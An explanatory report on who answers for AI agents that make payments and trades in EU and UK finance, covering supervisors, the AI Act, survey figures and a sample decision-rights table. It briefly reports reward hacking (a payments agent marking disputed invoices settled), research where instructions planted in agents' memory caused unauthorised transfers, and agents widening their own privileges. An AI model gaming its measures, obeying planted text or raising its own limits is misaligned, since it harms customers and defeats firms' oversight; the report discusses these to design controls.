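# Accountability, explanation and reversal when AI systems act in European finance

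## When a financial AI system acts instead of advising

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and carries them out through ordinary software, such as a payment interface, a trading system or a customer database, with little or no human action at each step. Banks, insurers and investment firms have used AI for years to score loan applicants, flag suspicious transactions and summarise documents, but a person usually read the output and then acted on it. An agent can itself move money, change a credit limit, place an order or alter a record.

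Trading algorithms already send orders and card systems already refuse payments without human approval, but these systems follow a fixed procedure or a narrow model for one kind of action. An agent built on a large language model works out its own sequence of steps from a general instruction, across whatever systems it can reach. In *The Mills Review*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Sheldon Mills described a shift among firms from AI that suggests what to do towards AI that is "empowered and trained" to do it.

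A wrong recommendation does no harm until somebody follows it, but a wrong action has usually taken effect by the time anybody notices. So supervisors have to ask who authorised the system to act, who answers for the result, what the firm must be able to explain and to show from its records, how fast someone can stop the system, and whether the firm can undo what happened. European financial law has answers to most of these questions for employees and conventional software, but lawyers, supervisors and researchers disagree about how well those answers apply to AI agents.

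### A cash-management example

A bank runs an AI agent that manages cash for its business customers. One day, the agent moves €40,000 between two of a small company's accounts, draws €25,000 on the company's credit line, and then pays a €60,000 invoice by instant transfer, which reaches the receiving account within seconds. The payment goes to the wrong account. No person approved any of the three steps before it took effect.

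The example is invented, but regulators have this kind of agent in mind. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond providing information and initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The agent in the example does three of those four things in a day.

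### Four degrees of autonomy

The €60,000 payment could have come about in four ways, and they differ in what a person has to do.

If the system only recommends, it produces a line of text, such as "Pay this invoice from this account today." An employee of the company reads it and decides whether to make the payment through the online bank. The system has no access to the payment interface.

If the system acts after human approval, it prepares the whole payment, which a named person must accept before it takes effect. Engineers and regulators often call this a "human in the loop".

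If the system acts while a person watches (a "human on the loop"), the person sees its actions on a screen, and each payment goes out unless they halt it. Firms can describe both this and prior approval as human oversight, but under prior approval no payment goes out while the person is away. Even an attentive watcher has only seconds to stop an instant transfer.

If the system acts alone within limits, the firm decides beforehand which accounts and payees it may use, up to what amount, and at what hours. Within those limits, nobody checks individual actions as they happen. People see a report afterwards, or an alert when the system reaches a limit. This is the "human out of the loop" case, and the agent in the example worked this way.

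An AI agent's autonomy is better described for each type of action than for the system as a whole. A bank could let an agent move money between a customer's own accounts without approval, require approval before it draws on the credit line, and only let it recommend payments to new payees. Each of these is a decision right, meaning a stated permission to take a given kind of action up to a given limit. A bank that describes its agent's autonomy as a single level is probably averaging over several decision rights.

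### Who supervises whom

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises a little over a hundred of the largest banking groups in the euro area, examining whether they are sound and have their risks under control. National authorities supervise the smaller banks, under the ECB's oversight. They also supervise most of what lies outside the ECB's remit: payment firms, investment firms, fund managers, insurers, and how firms treat their customers.

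Countries divide that work differently. In the Netherlands, the central bank supervises firms' soundness and the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) supervises their conduct. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) is a fair example of what a national authority does about AI in practice. The AFM sent firms a questionnaire, published the answers, and reminded the firms that their general duty under Dutch law to run a controlled and ethical business covers their use of AI.

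Three EU agencies sit above the national authorities: the European Banking Authority (EBA) for banking and payments, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for securities markets, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) for insurance and pensions. They mainly draft detailed rules and work to align national supervisors' practices. They supervise few firms themselves, though ESMA does supervise credit rating agencies. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports that ESMA has set up an expert group on AI with the national authorities to help align their practices.

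The United Kingdom left this system with Brexit. There the FCA supervises conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. EU rules don't bind a British bank at home, but its subsidiary in Dublin or Frankfurt has to follow them. The UK authorities are still worth following because they have addressed agents explicitly. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (23 November 2026) is a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services.

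### What binds a firm and what only signals

Much of what supervisors publish about AI is not law, but a reader can easily mistake a firm sentence in a speech for a legal duty. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech to a banking conference in Frankfurt in February, Machado (2026) described what supervisors want from banks that use AI. He represents the ECB on its Supervisory Board, so banks listened, but the speech did not oblige them to do anything. He linked his points about clear responsibility to the EBA's guidelines on internal governance, which rest on a directive. His points about cloud suppliers drew on an ECB guide to how it expects banks to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA is the EU law on information technology risk in financial firms, and its duties are binding.

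| Kind of document | Who makes it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | European Parliament and Council | Binds firms directly in every member state | DORA, the AI Act |
| Directive | European Parliament and Council | Binds member states, which must write it into national law | Capital Requirements Directive |
| Technical standard | EBA, ESMA or EIOPA drafts it, the European Commission adopts it | Binds firms as a regulation does | Standards on technology risk under DORA |
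| Guideline | EBA, ESMA or EIOPA | Authorities and firms must make every effort to comply; an authority that declines must give its reasons | EBA guidelines on internal governance |
| Supervisory guide | ECB or a national authority | Not binding; sets out what the supervisor will look for | ECB guide on outsourcing cloud services |
| Speech | An official | None; signals where supervisors will look | Machado's Frankfurt speech |

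The lower rows matter more in practice than their legal status suggests. In a supervisory expectation, a supervisor says what it will look for when it applies the law, and the same supervisor later inspects the bank. If the ECB finds a weakness, it can issue a binding decision requiring that bank to fix it. A bank can still argue to its supervisor that the law allows another way of reaching the same end, and sometimes win, but it cannot make that argument against the text of DORA.

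The British system has a similar hierarchy, with Acts of Parliament at the top, then the binding FCA and PRA rulebooks, then non-binding guidance and expectations. The FCA's page on agents belongs in the last group.

### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classifies systems by their purpose. Its strictest regular duties, including those on human oversight, explanation and logs, apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists two high-risk uses aimed at finance. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or setting their credit score, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for natural persons in life and health insurance. Duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it under its own authority.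 By default, national financial supervisors enforce the high-risk duties against the firms they already supervise.

Neither entry depends on whether the system acts. A scoring tool that only advises a loan officer about a mortgage applicant can be high-risk, while the cash-management agent is not, even though it moves millions between corporate accounts. Its customer is a company, and the credit entry covers only natural persons. It also drew on an existing credit line without assessing anyone's creditworthiness, and transfers and payments aren't on the list. The agent would be high-risk if it assessed a consumer's finances and then raised her credit limit. A sole trader is also a natural person in law, so if a bank sells one agent to all its small-business customers, some of the agent's uses may be high-risk and others not.

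Some evidence suggests that most systems in use fall outside the high-risk category. ESMA saw no apparent high-risk uses among the 836 that firms reported to it in 2025. But firms in securities markets seldom score individuals for credit, so a survey of retail lenders would produce different results.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in the regulated products covered by the Act's Annex I. The duties for the Annex III uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, delayed the start, and its recitals cite late technical standards and the slow creation of national governance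 and conformity assessment. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). By October 2026, the Parliament's researchers counted one published harmonised standard for AI systems, on quality management, with the rest under development.

Other parts of the Act already apply to agents of any class. The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and most of the remaining rules since August 2026, including a duty to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the Act also applies to providers established outside the EU if they place systems on the EU market. This matters in finance because only 8% of the outside AI suppliers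 that firms named to ESMA are based in the EU.

The AI Act therefore adds little now for an agent like the one in the example, and it will probably add little after December 2027. Most of the rules that apply to such an agent come from financial law.

### How common acting systems are

Surveys consistently find that nearly every large bank uses AI and that few firms of any kind let it handle money without human supervision. Their findings on the uses between these two extremes differ considerably, partly because the surveys cover different firms and use different questions.

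The broadest figure comes from the ECB's annual data collection on innovative technologies. More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI "in some form", as Machado put it in February 2026. The figure counts banks that use any fraud model or document search tool, so quoting it as evidence about agents is a misuse.

In the third quarter of 2025, ESMA and several national authorities asked firms about AI agents. They received 728 responses covering 836 uses of AI, of which 429 were in production and 391 in development or experimentation. About 87% of the uses were internal only. About 17% were agentic, which ESMA defined as a large language model with access to outside tools, for example to run code, use the internet or perform trades. Firms classed 5% of all uses, and 10% of the agentic ones, as highly autonomous, with the human out of the loop.

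Those percentages come to roughly 140 agentic uses, about 14 of them highly autonomous. Some 40 uses overall were highly autonomous, so most of the systems that ran without a person were not agents in ESMA's sense and were presumably older kinds of automation. The sample is also heavily skewed. Portugal and Malta supplied about 44% of the responses, while only ten firms responded from Germany and five from Luxembourg, the EU's largest fund centre. At least 63% of respondents had fewer than fifty staff. Large firms use AI much more, so the survey may well understate what they were doing with it.

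The Dutch figures are lower still. The AFM surveyed 323 investment firms, fund managers, proprietary traders, trading venues and depositaries in the first half of 2025, but didn't publish the results until April 2026. It defined agents as systems that can autonomously perform actions for a user with minimal or no human intervention. Of the firms surveyed, 253 (78%) had no plan to introduce agents within twelve months. Trading venues were keener, but the sample included only thirteen of them. The twelve months have since passed, and we can't know from the survey how many firms kept to their plans. The answers about policy may stay accurate for longer. 287 firms (89%) had no formal policy on using agents, and seven had written one specifically for them.

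The UK figures are the most recent and the most detailed. The Bank of England and the FCA published them on 26 October 2026 in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Responses came from 196 firms, but only 105 completed the full survey with its questions on agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), these firms answered as follows:

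- 80% had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year.
- 80% used agents for decision support.
- 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, where certain actions need human approval.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and execute actions with limited human involvement at the time.

The 2% figure, which amounts to about two firms, understates how many firms have systems that act. An agent that executes actions within predefined rules also acts, and may well act alone within limits. The share is nearer to half if these agents are counted. But even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Coding and office productivity agents were the most widespread. An agent that rewrites a bank's software can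 also do damage, though of a different kind from a misdirected payment.

The comparison over time is weak. In the full group of 196, 86% used AI in 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported 75% for 2024 and 58% for 2022, but the regulators warned that the respondents and scope had changed.

Other surveys show how much the results depend on wording. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit organisation, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% with "broad autonomy" in the British survey a few months later. Differences between the samples can hardly explain such a wide gap. More likely, one survey counted any autonomy and the other counted only the most extensive kind. *An eye on AI in financial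 services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarised a global survey that used a third measure. It found that over half of firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon's lawyers thought the 21% were probably mostly financial technology companies.

The move towards AI agents in finance is clearer than how widely firms use them now. In December 2025, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling said they were working with the FCA to prepare trials of agents with retail customers, after using them in the back office, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, has asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, according to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry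 report on AI in financial services*.

All of these figures are based on firms' own reports. They count firms or uses rather than actions, so an agent that makes ten thousand payments a day counts the same as one that files expense claims. They do not include error rates. A firm that reports human approval may have a reviewer who checks carefully or one who approves everything without checking, and the figures do not distinguish between the two. Firms that answer a voluntary questionnaire may also differ from those that ignore it, and the UK regulators presented their results as evidence about the participants only.

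Some firms may not know whether they have AI agents. At 237 of the AFM's 323 firms, every employee had free access to public generative AI applications, and more than a third of the firms had no technical or procedural controls on how staff use AI tools. A compliance officer at such a firm could report in good faith that it had no agents while an employee was running one.

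## The view that existing rules already cover systems that act

European financial supervisors mostly hold that the law already establishes who is responsible for what an AI agent does. A licensed firm is responsible for everything that happens in its business, whether an employee, a spreadsheet or an AI agent carries it out, and its management body (the board and top executives) is responsible for the firm. Supporters call this approach technology-neutral because the rules apply to activities such as lending, paying and trading, and to the risks these create, whatever tools a firm uses.

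In the cash-management example, the agent sent a customer's €60,000 to the wrong account. On the technology-neutral view, the bank made that payment. The agent has no legal personality, so no court can hold it liable and no supervisor can fine it. If the bank told its supervisor that the agent had acted on its own, it would only be admitting that its controls had failed.

Incentives are another reason to hold this view. If a bank carried less responsibility for an agent's payments than for a clerk's, it would have a reason to move risky work to agents, and if it carried more, it would have a reason to keep using clerks even where they make more mistakes. Machado told his Frankfurt audience that the ECB supervises how banks apply technologies and how this affects their risks, not the technologies themselves. He treated AI as one source of risk among others, including tokenisation (the recording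 of assets as digital tokens).

### The management body's duties

The Capital Requirements Directive obliges every EU bank to have clear lines of responsibility and effective processes for identifying, managing and reporting its risks. The management body must define these arrangements, oversee them and account for how they work. It must also approve and periodically review the bank's risk strategy. If the bank breaks the rules, supervisors can penalise individual members of the management body whom national law holds responsible.

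These duties apply whether or not a firm uses AI, which supporters consider a strength. An agent that can draw on customers' credit lines creates operational risk, which EU capital rules define as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The management body has to decide how much of that risk to accept, as it does for fraud or clerical error.

The EBA's guidelines on internal governance turn the duties into procedures, one of which is directly relevant to agents. A bank should have a policy, approved by its management body, for new products, significant changes to existing ones, and material changes to its processes and systems. The risk and compliance functions should have a say before a change goes live. If the cash-management tool goes from recommending payments to making them, that is a material change on any reasonable reading. Somebody therefore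 has to assess the change, and somebody with the authority to refuse it has to approve it, before the first payment goes out.

A recent amendment to the directive, which member states were due to apply from January 2026, ties responsibility more closely to individuals. Banks must keep a written statement of the role and duties of each executive board member, senior manager and head of a key function, and a map of who reports to whom. A supervisor should therefore be able to identify the person responsible for the cash-management agent. Insurers and investment firms have their own EU laws, Solvency II and MiFID II, which also place final responsibility on the board.

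### Three lines of defence

The EBA guidelines divide risk control in a bank among three groups, which bankers call the three lines of defence. Business units take risks and manage them from day to day. The risk and compliance functions check on them and can challenge them. Internal audit examines the work of both and reports to the management body.

For the cash-management agent, the business unit would be the team that sells the service. It decides which accounts the agent can reach and how much money it can move, and it is responsible for the losses. A risk officer might object that an instant payment to a new payee shouldn't go out without human approval. A compliance officer would look at payment law and money-laundering checks. A year later, an internal auditor would test whether the limits had worked in practice and whether anyone had read the alerts.

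Machado wants a bank's risk appetite, its statement of how much risk of each kind it will accept, to cover the risks from AI. He also wants the risk and compliance functions to assess important uses before launch, and monitoring afterwards to give senior managers enough information to stay in charge.

The monitoring matters because an agent that passes its tests may still go wrong later. In *Encouraging innovation, managing risks*, Montagner (2026), who represents the ECB on its Supervisory Board, drew on research by the AI company Anthropic into "reward hacking". This happens when an AI system finds a way to score well on a measure of its work without doing the work. Such a system looks fine in testing because it is exploiting the test. A payments agent that its owners judge by the number of invoices outstanding could, for instance, learn to mark disputed invoices as settled. Montagner concluded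 that banks can't rely on initial testing and validation, and need monitoring and human accountability for as long as a system runs.

He presented this as a demand on banks' own governance and did not call for new law. He said existing governance supervision gives the financial sector a strong foundation for applying the AI Act.

### DORA and AI as information technology

An AI agent is software, so DORA applies to it. Under Article 5, the management body bears ultimate responsibility for managing the firm's technology risk. It must set clear roles for everyone who works on technology and decide how much technology risk the firm will tolerate. It must approve the plans for continuity, recovery and technology audits, and provide a budget. It must also set a policy for outside suppliers and arrange to hear about major incidents. Directors can't properly leave the subject to the engineers, because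 they must keep their knowledge up to date with regular training.

Other parts of DORA apply more directly to what an agent does. A firm must restrict access to its systems and data to what approved tasks require. The technical standards under DORA require it to uniquely identify both the people and the systems that access its information, which makes it hard to justify letting an agent use an employee's login. If the firm rents the underlying model from a supplier, it remains fully responsible for complying with the law. Its contract must also meet DORA's conditions, which for important functions include rights to audit the supplier.

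Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has applied this reasoning to AI in the most detail. Its *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), a 38-page guide dated 18 December, covers the development, testing, operation and retirement of AI systems, as well as cloud services and cyber and data security. It treats AI throughout as one more kind of information and communication technology (ICT). The guide is aimed particularly at banks and at insurers under Solvency II, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI*. PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* notes that it is expressly non-binding. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) interprets the guide as requiring firms to fully embed AI, and large language models in particular, in their existing governance,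 testing and supplier controls.

The guide gives about two of its 38 pages to governance and organisation, and most of the rest to building, running and securing systems. That balance is reasonable for a guide to technology risk, but it shows the limits of treating an agent as an IT system. DORA defines technology risk mainly by what may compromise the security of systems, operations or services. When the cash-management agent paid the wrong account, it used valid credentials, every server was running, and no intruder was involved. A bank could argue that the payment was a bad business decision, not a technology incident. Capital rules would still count the loss as operational risk, but the bank might never report it under DORA, and supervisors who rely on incident reports to spot problems with agents could miss it.

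Since July 2026, BaFin has also been a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, which means it enforces the Act against the financial firms it supervises. Supporters of the technology-neutral view think this is the right arrangement because the supervisor that knows a bank's controls also judges its AI. In practice, the role will stay small until the high-risk duties start, and even then it will hardly affect agents like the one in the example.

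### A named person in Britain

The UK has gone further in tying responsibility to individuals. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, a person needs a regulator's approval before taking up a senior role. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and larger firms must keep a map that shows how the responsibilities fit together. The regulators can act against a manager personally if they prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

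At a British bank, the person responsible for the cash-management agent would probably be the chief operations officer, who answers for technology, or the head of business banking. The bank must make someone responsible, but it can choose who. Within the EU, Ireland has had a similar regime since 2024.

Regulators have already used the regime to fine a manager over a technology failure. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB had enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. There was no special rule for platform migrations. The case is good evidence that general duties can be enforced when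 new technical problems arise, though the fine on Abarca came five years after the failure.

The FCA applied the same reasoning to agents in November 2026. Albu reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether they built the AI system in-house or bought it. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), written for financial advisers, put this point in its headline. The FCA also relies on the Consumer Duty, an existing rule that requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and support their financial objectives. Firms also have to consider the resilience of their commercial partners and how to deal with customers who send their own agents.

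The FCA takes a similar view of companies outside finance. A business that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice, because these may be regulated activities. The FCA says it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. But Parliament sets the boundary of regulation, and the FCA can't change it. A product that starts outside the boundary may cross it as the provider adds functions, so the FCA plans to keep assessing agentic services after launch.

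On this page, the FCA does ask for some things that are specific to agents. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks follow, and which controls they need both in real time and under stress. This is probably best read as only spelling out what reasonable steps look like for this kind of tool, and the FCA leaves the choice of controls to the firm.

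### The EBA's mapping and the ECB's priorities

The most systematic official support for the view comes from the EBA, which published a factsheet on 21 November 2025 comparing the AI Act with EU banking and payments law. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions between the two and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Four days later, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance. According to Bird & Bird, both documents emphasise proportionate implementation without unnecessary regulatory burden.

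People sometimes conclude more from the mapping than it supports. The EBA focused on credit scoring of individuals, the high-risk use that matters most to banks, and examined whether a bank could comply with both the high-risk duties and banking law. A bank evidently can, but two consistent laws can still leave out the same thing. Comparing them reveals little about whether anything is missing for the cash-management agent, which the high-risk duties don't cover.

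The ECB has preferred to monitor banks' use of AI and ask questions. In its priorities for 2026-28, the ECB (2025) placed banks' AI strategies, governance and risk management in a medium to long-term programme, separate from its five objectives for fixing known weaknesses. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the ECB planned to hold workshops on generative AI with selected banks and to cooperate with the EBA and the authorities that enforce the AI Act. The same programme included targeted on-site inspections of how banks handle risk data, an older concern.

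On 19 November 2026 the ECB published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026). In announcing them, the ECB (2026) named banks' financial and operational resilience as the focus, having already placed AI under operational resilience. Ten days earlier, the chair of its Supervisory Board had briefed euro area finance ministers. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for that meeting, reported that more than 90% of supervised banks use AI tools, with 85% using generative AI. It also reported that every bank under ECB supervision had until the end of October to submit an action plan on the risks of frontier AI models, the most capable ones.

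That demand shows that the ECB can act on AI quickly without new legislation, which supports the case for technology-neutral rules. The overview attributes the demand mainly to the threat from attackers, who can use such models to find and exploit weaknesses in banks' systems more cheaply. A bank could presumably write a good plan against those attacks and still have no limit on what its own AI agents may pay.

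### Ownership split between departments

Machado's speech contains the view's best-known sentence, that AI "does not dilute responsibility", but also the most awkward evidence against relying on it. Supervisors keep finding banks where responsibility for AI is split across IT, data science teams, business lines and control functions, with no clear framework for who is accountable. He called this problematic and said banks must govern AI as a core business topic, not as a side project of the technology department.

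An agent makes such a split easy. In the example, data scientists chose the model, IT staff gave it credentials for the payment interface, and the business team wrote its instructions. Compliance approved an earlier version that could only recommend payments, and nobody told them about the upgrade. When the €60,000 goes astray, each department can show that it did its part. The management body remains legally accountable, but its members may not know the agent exists.

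Supporters can reasonably reply that the Capital Requirements Directive already requires well-defined and consistent lines of responsibility, so a bank with fragmented ownership of its AI systems is breaking an existing rule. A supervisor can already order the bank to name an owner. In their view, the problem is compliance and enforcement, and a new law on agents would face the same problem.

The reply seems right about the law but is less reassuring about practice, since the duty has existed for more than a decade and supervisors "continue to encounter" the problem. Machado named no bank and mentioned no penalty. But his evidence isn't mainly about agents. The workshops he described involved banks that use AI in credit risk and fraud detection, where systems mostly score and flag, and many of those banks told the ECB that they felt well equipped. Montagner heard the same confidence at the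 workshops, but still listed clear accountability for AI-driven decisions among what many banks have yet to put in place.

### What the responsible person must do beforehand

A rule can make someone accountable for a payment without specifying what that person must do before an AI agent makes it. The existing rules assign some accountability and specify some of these prior steps.

| Rules | Who answers | What has to happen before an agent acts | What the firm decides for itself |
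|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Requirements Directive | The management body | It approves a risk strategy and clear lines of responsibility | How much risk from agents to accept |
| EBA guidelines on internal governance | The management body, with business units managing their own risks | Risk and compliance functions take part in assessing a material change | Which actions need human approval |
| DORA | The management body | The firm tests the system and limits its access to what the task requires | How large a payment the task requires |
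| Senior Managers Regime | A named senior manager | The manager takes reasonable steps to prevent a breach | Which steps are reasonable, subject to a regulator's later judgement |

Current law therefore imposes duties before anything goes wrong, as well as assigning blame afterwards. A bank that connected an agent to its payment system without an assessment, a test or any restriction on access would be in breach before the agent made any payment. But the general rules leave open what the bank decides to allow. One bank might require human approval for every new payee, while another might let its agent send up to €100,000 to any account in Europe at any time and have a well-documented assessment to support this. Both could have followed every procedure in the table.

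The supervisor can still object to the €100,000 limit, because the law also requires risk management to be sound. But it would have to rely on its own judgement, because there is no fixed standard to cite, and it would first have to learn that the limit existed. Some firms may have written nothing down. The lack of formal policies on agents in the Dutch survey is weak evidence of this, since most of those firms had no plans to use agents.

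This openness works fairly well for employees. No EU law sets the amount that a junior treasury clerk may send, and banks manage with internal limits and a second signature. Supporters of the technology-neutral view would treat an agent the same way. The comparison is fair for the decision right, but a clerk also comes with unwritten safeguards. She sends a few dozen payments a day, notices when an invoice looks odd, asks a colleague, and worries about her job. These habits would often prevent damage if her employer set her limit too high. A bank can't assume that an agent has similar safeguards, so an error in setting its limit matters more.

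The TSB case illustrates the same difficulty for named managers. The PRA could judge what Abarca should have done because rules and long practice on outsourcing already described how a bank checks a supplier. For agents, that practice is only now forming. A manager who asks today which steps a regulator will consider reasonable gets a list of things to understand. The FCA has begun to add detail. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice, and O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA has said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The Mills Review is part of the same effort.

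The ECB hasn't published a general guide to AI systems that act, and its hints are hard to interpret. ECB Watch's *AI Principles*, a newsletter commentary on an earlier speech by Machado, lists among his expectations that humans must remain in the loop and ultimately responsible for all decisions. "In the loop" could mean that a person must approve each action, which would prevent banks from letting an agent act alone within limits. The ECB would then have dropped its neutrality, since it makes no such demand of the systems that refuse card payments. The phrase could also mean only that some person answers for the result, which existing law already requires. A bank designing an agent needs to know which meaning applies, and it can't work this out from the ECB's neutrality.

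### Whether detailed rules would age

Supporters also want to keep the rules general because detailed ones would soon be out of date. The AI Act gives some evidence for this. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. The delay to the high-risk duties also shows how long detailed standards take. A rulebook for bank AI written in 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots that give wrong answers and barely covered software that sends money, and banks would now be paying people to comply with it.

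Detailed rules can also be a poor fit from the start. ECB Watch hopes that the ECB will not be too prescriptive, because a credit scoring system and a customer service chatbot carry different risks, and banks differ in their business and organisation. A single payment cap for all agents would be too high for a student's current account and far too low for a multinational's treasury. Firms may also assume that meeting a detailed rule is all they have to do. However, ECB officials privately told ECB Watch that supervisors would eventually require each bank to have a written AI policy, with governance and risk controls for all its AI systems. That would be a modest step towards detail, and it would let a supervisor see the €100,000 limit before anything went wrong.

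The argument that specific rules become outdated is strong against rules that describe a technology, but much weaker against rules that describe an action. For example, a rule could require any system that can send money without human approval to have a limit on amounts, a record of who set the limit and a tested way to stop the system. This rule would be specific but technology-neutral, because it would apply equally to a language model, its successor and a twenty-year-old script. DORA already contains rules of this type. Whatever software failed, a firm must send its supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The EU's rules for trading algorithms have also set out specific controls since 2018, and they cover programs that legislators did not foresee when they wrote the rules.

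## The view that AI agents need limits of their own

Some industry bodies and supervisors agree that a firm is responsible for whatever its AI agents do, but think this is not enough. They want a firm, before it lets an agent act, to write down which decisions the agent may make, require human approval for critical actions, and make sure a person can step in while the agent runs. In the cash-management example, the bank is responsible for the misdirected €60,000 under either view. Supporters of specific limits would also want the bank to be able to show, before any money moved, who had decided that the agent could send that much.

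### Why general responsibility may not be enough

Any agent that can act has decision rights, whether or not anybody has written them down. If a bank gives its agent a login to the payment interface and sets no other limit, the agent can pay anyone any amount that the interface accepts. The bank has then chosen a limit by default, and whoever configured the login probably made that choice. A general duty to manage risk soundly ought to prevent this, but it doesn't tell that person what limits to set.

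An attacker may be able to get around limits that are stated only in the agent's instructions, though that would be the simplest place to put them. A language model takes in its instructions, its stored notes and the invoices it processes as text, and text planted in any of them may change what the agent does. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study of AI in trading, describes research on agents that trade cryptocurrency. After researchers inserted malicious instructions into the agents' long-term memory, an agent could make unauthorised transfers as if they served its original goal. The AFM also lists accepting faked authority among the defects that researchers have demonstrated in agents.

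This is the best evidence for the view because it shows why a limit has to sit outside the model. It comes from research rather than banks' live systems, so it shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

Limits can also weaken after launch. *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a European Financial Services Round Table (EFR) paper by security specialists from large banks and insurers, warns of "drift", in which changes to tools, instructions or policies give an agent more autonomy than anyone approved. Something like this happened in the example, where compliance had approved an agent that only recommended payments, and compliance never heard about the upgrade. A written list of what the agent could do would have given someone a chance to notice the change.

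Firms want more detail too. UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade body, told a forum of regulators that it was unclear "at least for now" how existing principles apply to AI agents, particularly on liability.

### How a decision-rights table works

A decision-rights table has a row for each kind of action an agent might take and a column for each limit. The amount column needs two figures, one for a single action and one for a running total, because many small payments can add up to a large one. The counterparty column usually lists approved payees, and it should identify them by account number because in a common invoice fraud, the fraudster keeps a supplier's name but changes the account. The time window limits the agent to hours when someone is available to respond to an alert.

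Another column names the person who can widen a limit. The EFR wants firms to ensure that agents can't raise their own privileges or alter policies, logs or access rights. A bank would also be wise not to let a manager whose bonus depends on payment volumes decide whether to widen a limit. If an agent can start other agents, they have to share its allowance, or it could multiply the allowance by making copies of itself. The AFM similarly suggests that in trading, a sub-agent would inherit the regulatory status of its parent system.

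The last column covers what happens when an agent reaches a limit. The software can refuse the action, hold it until a named person decides, or halt the agent. A held action also needs a deadline and a backup for the named person. A payment that nobody has approved by the deadline should lapse.

For the cash-management agent, a bank might draw up the following table, with invented amounts.

| Action | Amount without approval | Counterparty | Time window | Who can widen it | At the limit |
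|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move money between the customer's own accounts | €50,000 per transfer, €100,000 a day | Accounts the customer has listed | Any time | The customer's finance director, up to a ceiling set by the bank | Refuse and alert the customer |
| Draw on the credit line | €10,000 a day | The customer's main account | Working days, 8:00 to 18:00 | A credit officer at the bank, with the customer's consent | Hold for the finance director; lapse after four hours |
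| Pay a known supplier | €20,000 per payment, €50,000 a day | Account numbers the customer has approved | Working days, 8:00 to 17:00 | The finance director, up to a ceiling set by the bank | Hold for the finance director, then her deputy; lapse at 17:00 |
| Pay a new payee or a changed account number | None | None | None | The head of business banking, after a risk and compliance review | Prepare the payment and hold it for the finance director |
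| Change the payee list, the limits or the logs | None | None | None | Nobody | Refuse, halt the agent and alert the bank's security team |

The agent proposes a payment, and a separate program checks it against the table before anything reaches the payment interface. The EFR recommends fixed rules for this check and warns against relying on a language model's reasoning alone. Hidden text in an invoice may mislead the agent, but it can't change the result of comparing two account numbers.

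Under this table, the agent could have moved the €40,000 on its own. The €25,000 draw and the €60,000 payment would have needed the finance director's approval, and she might still have approved the wrong account. She would not see smaller errors at all, such as a €15,000 invoice paid to the wrong regular supplier.

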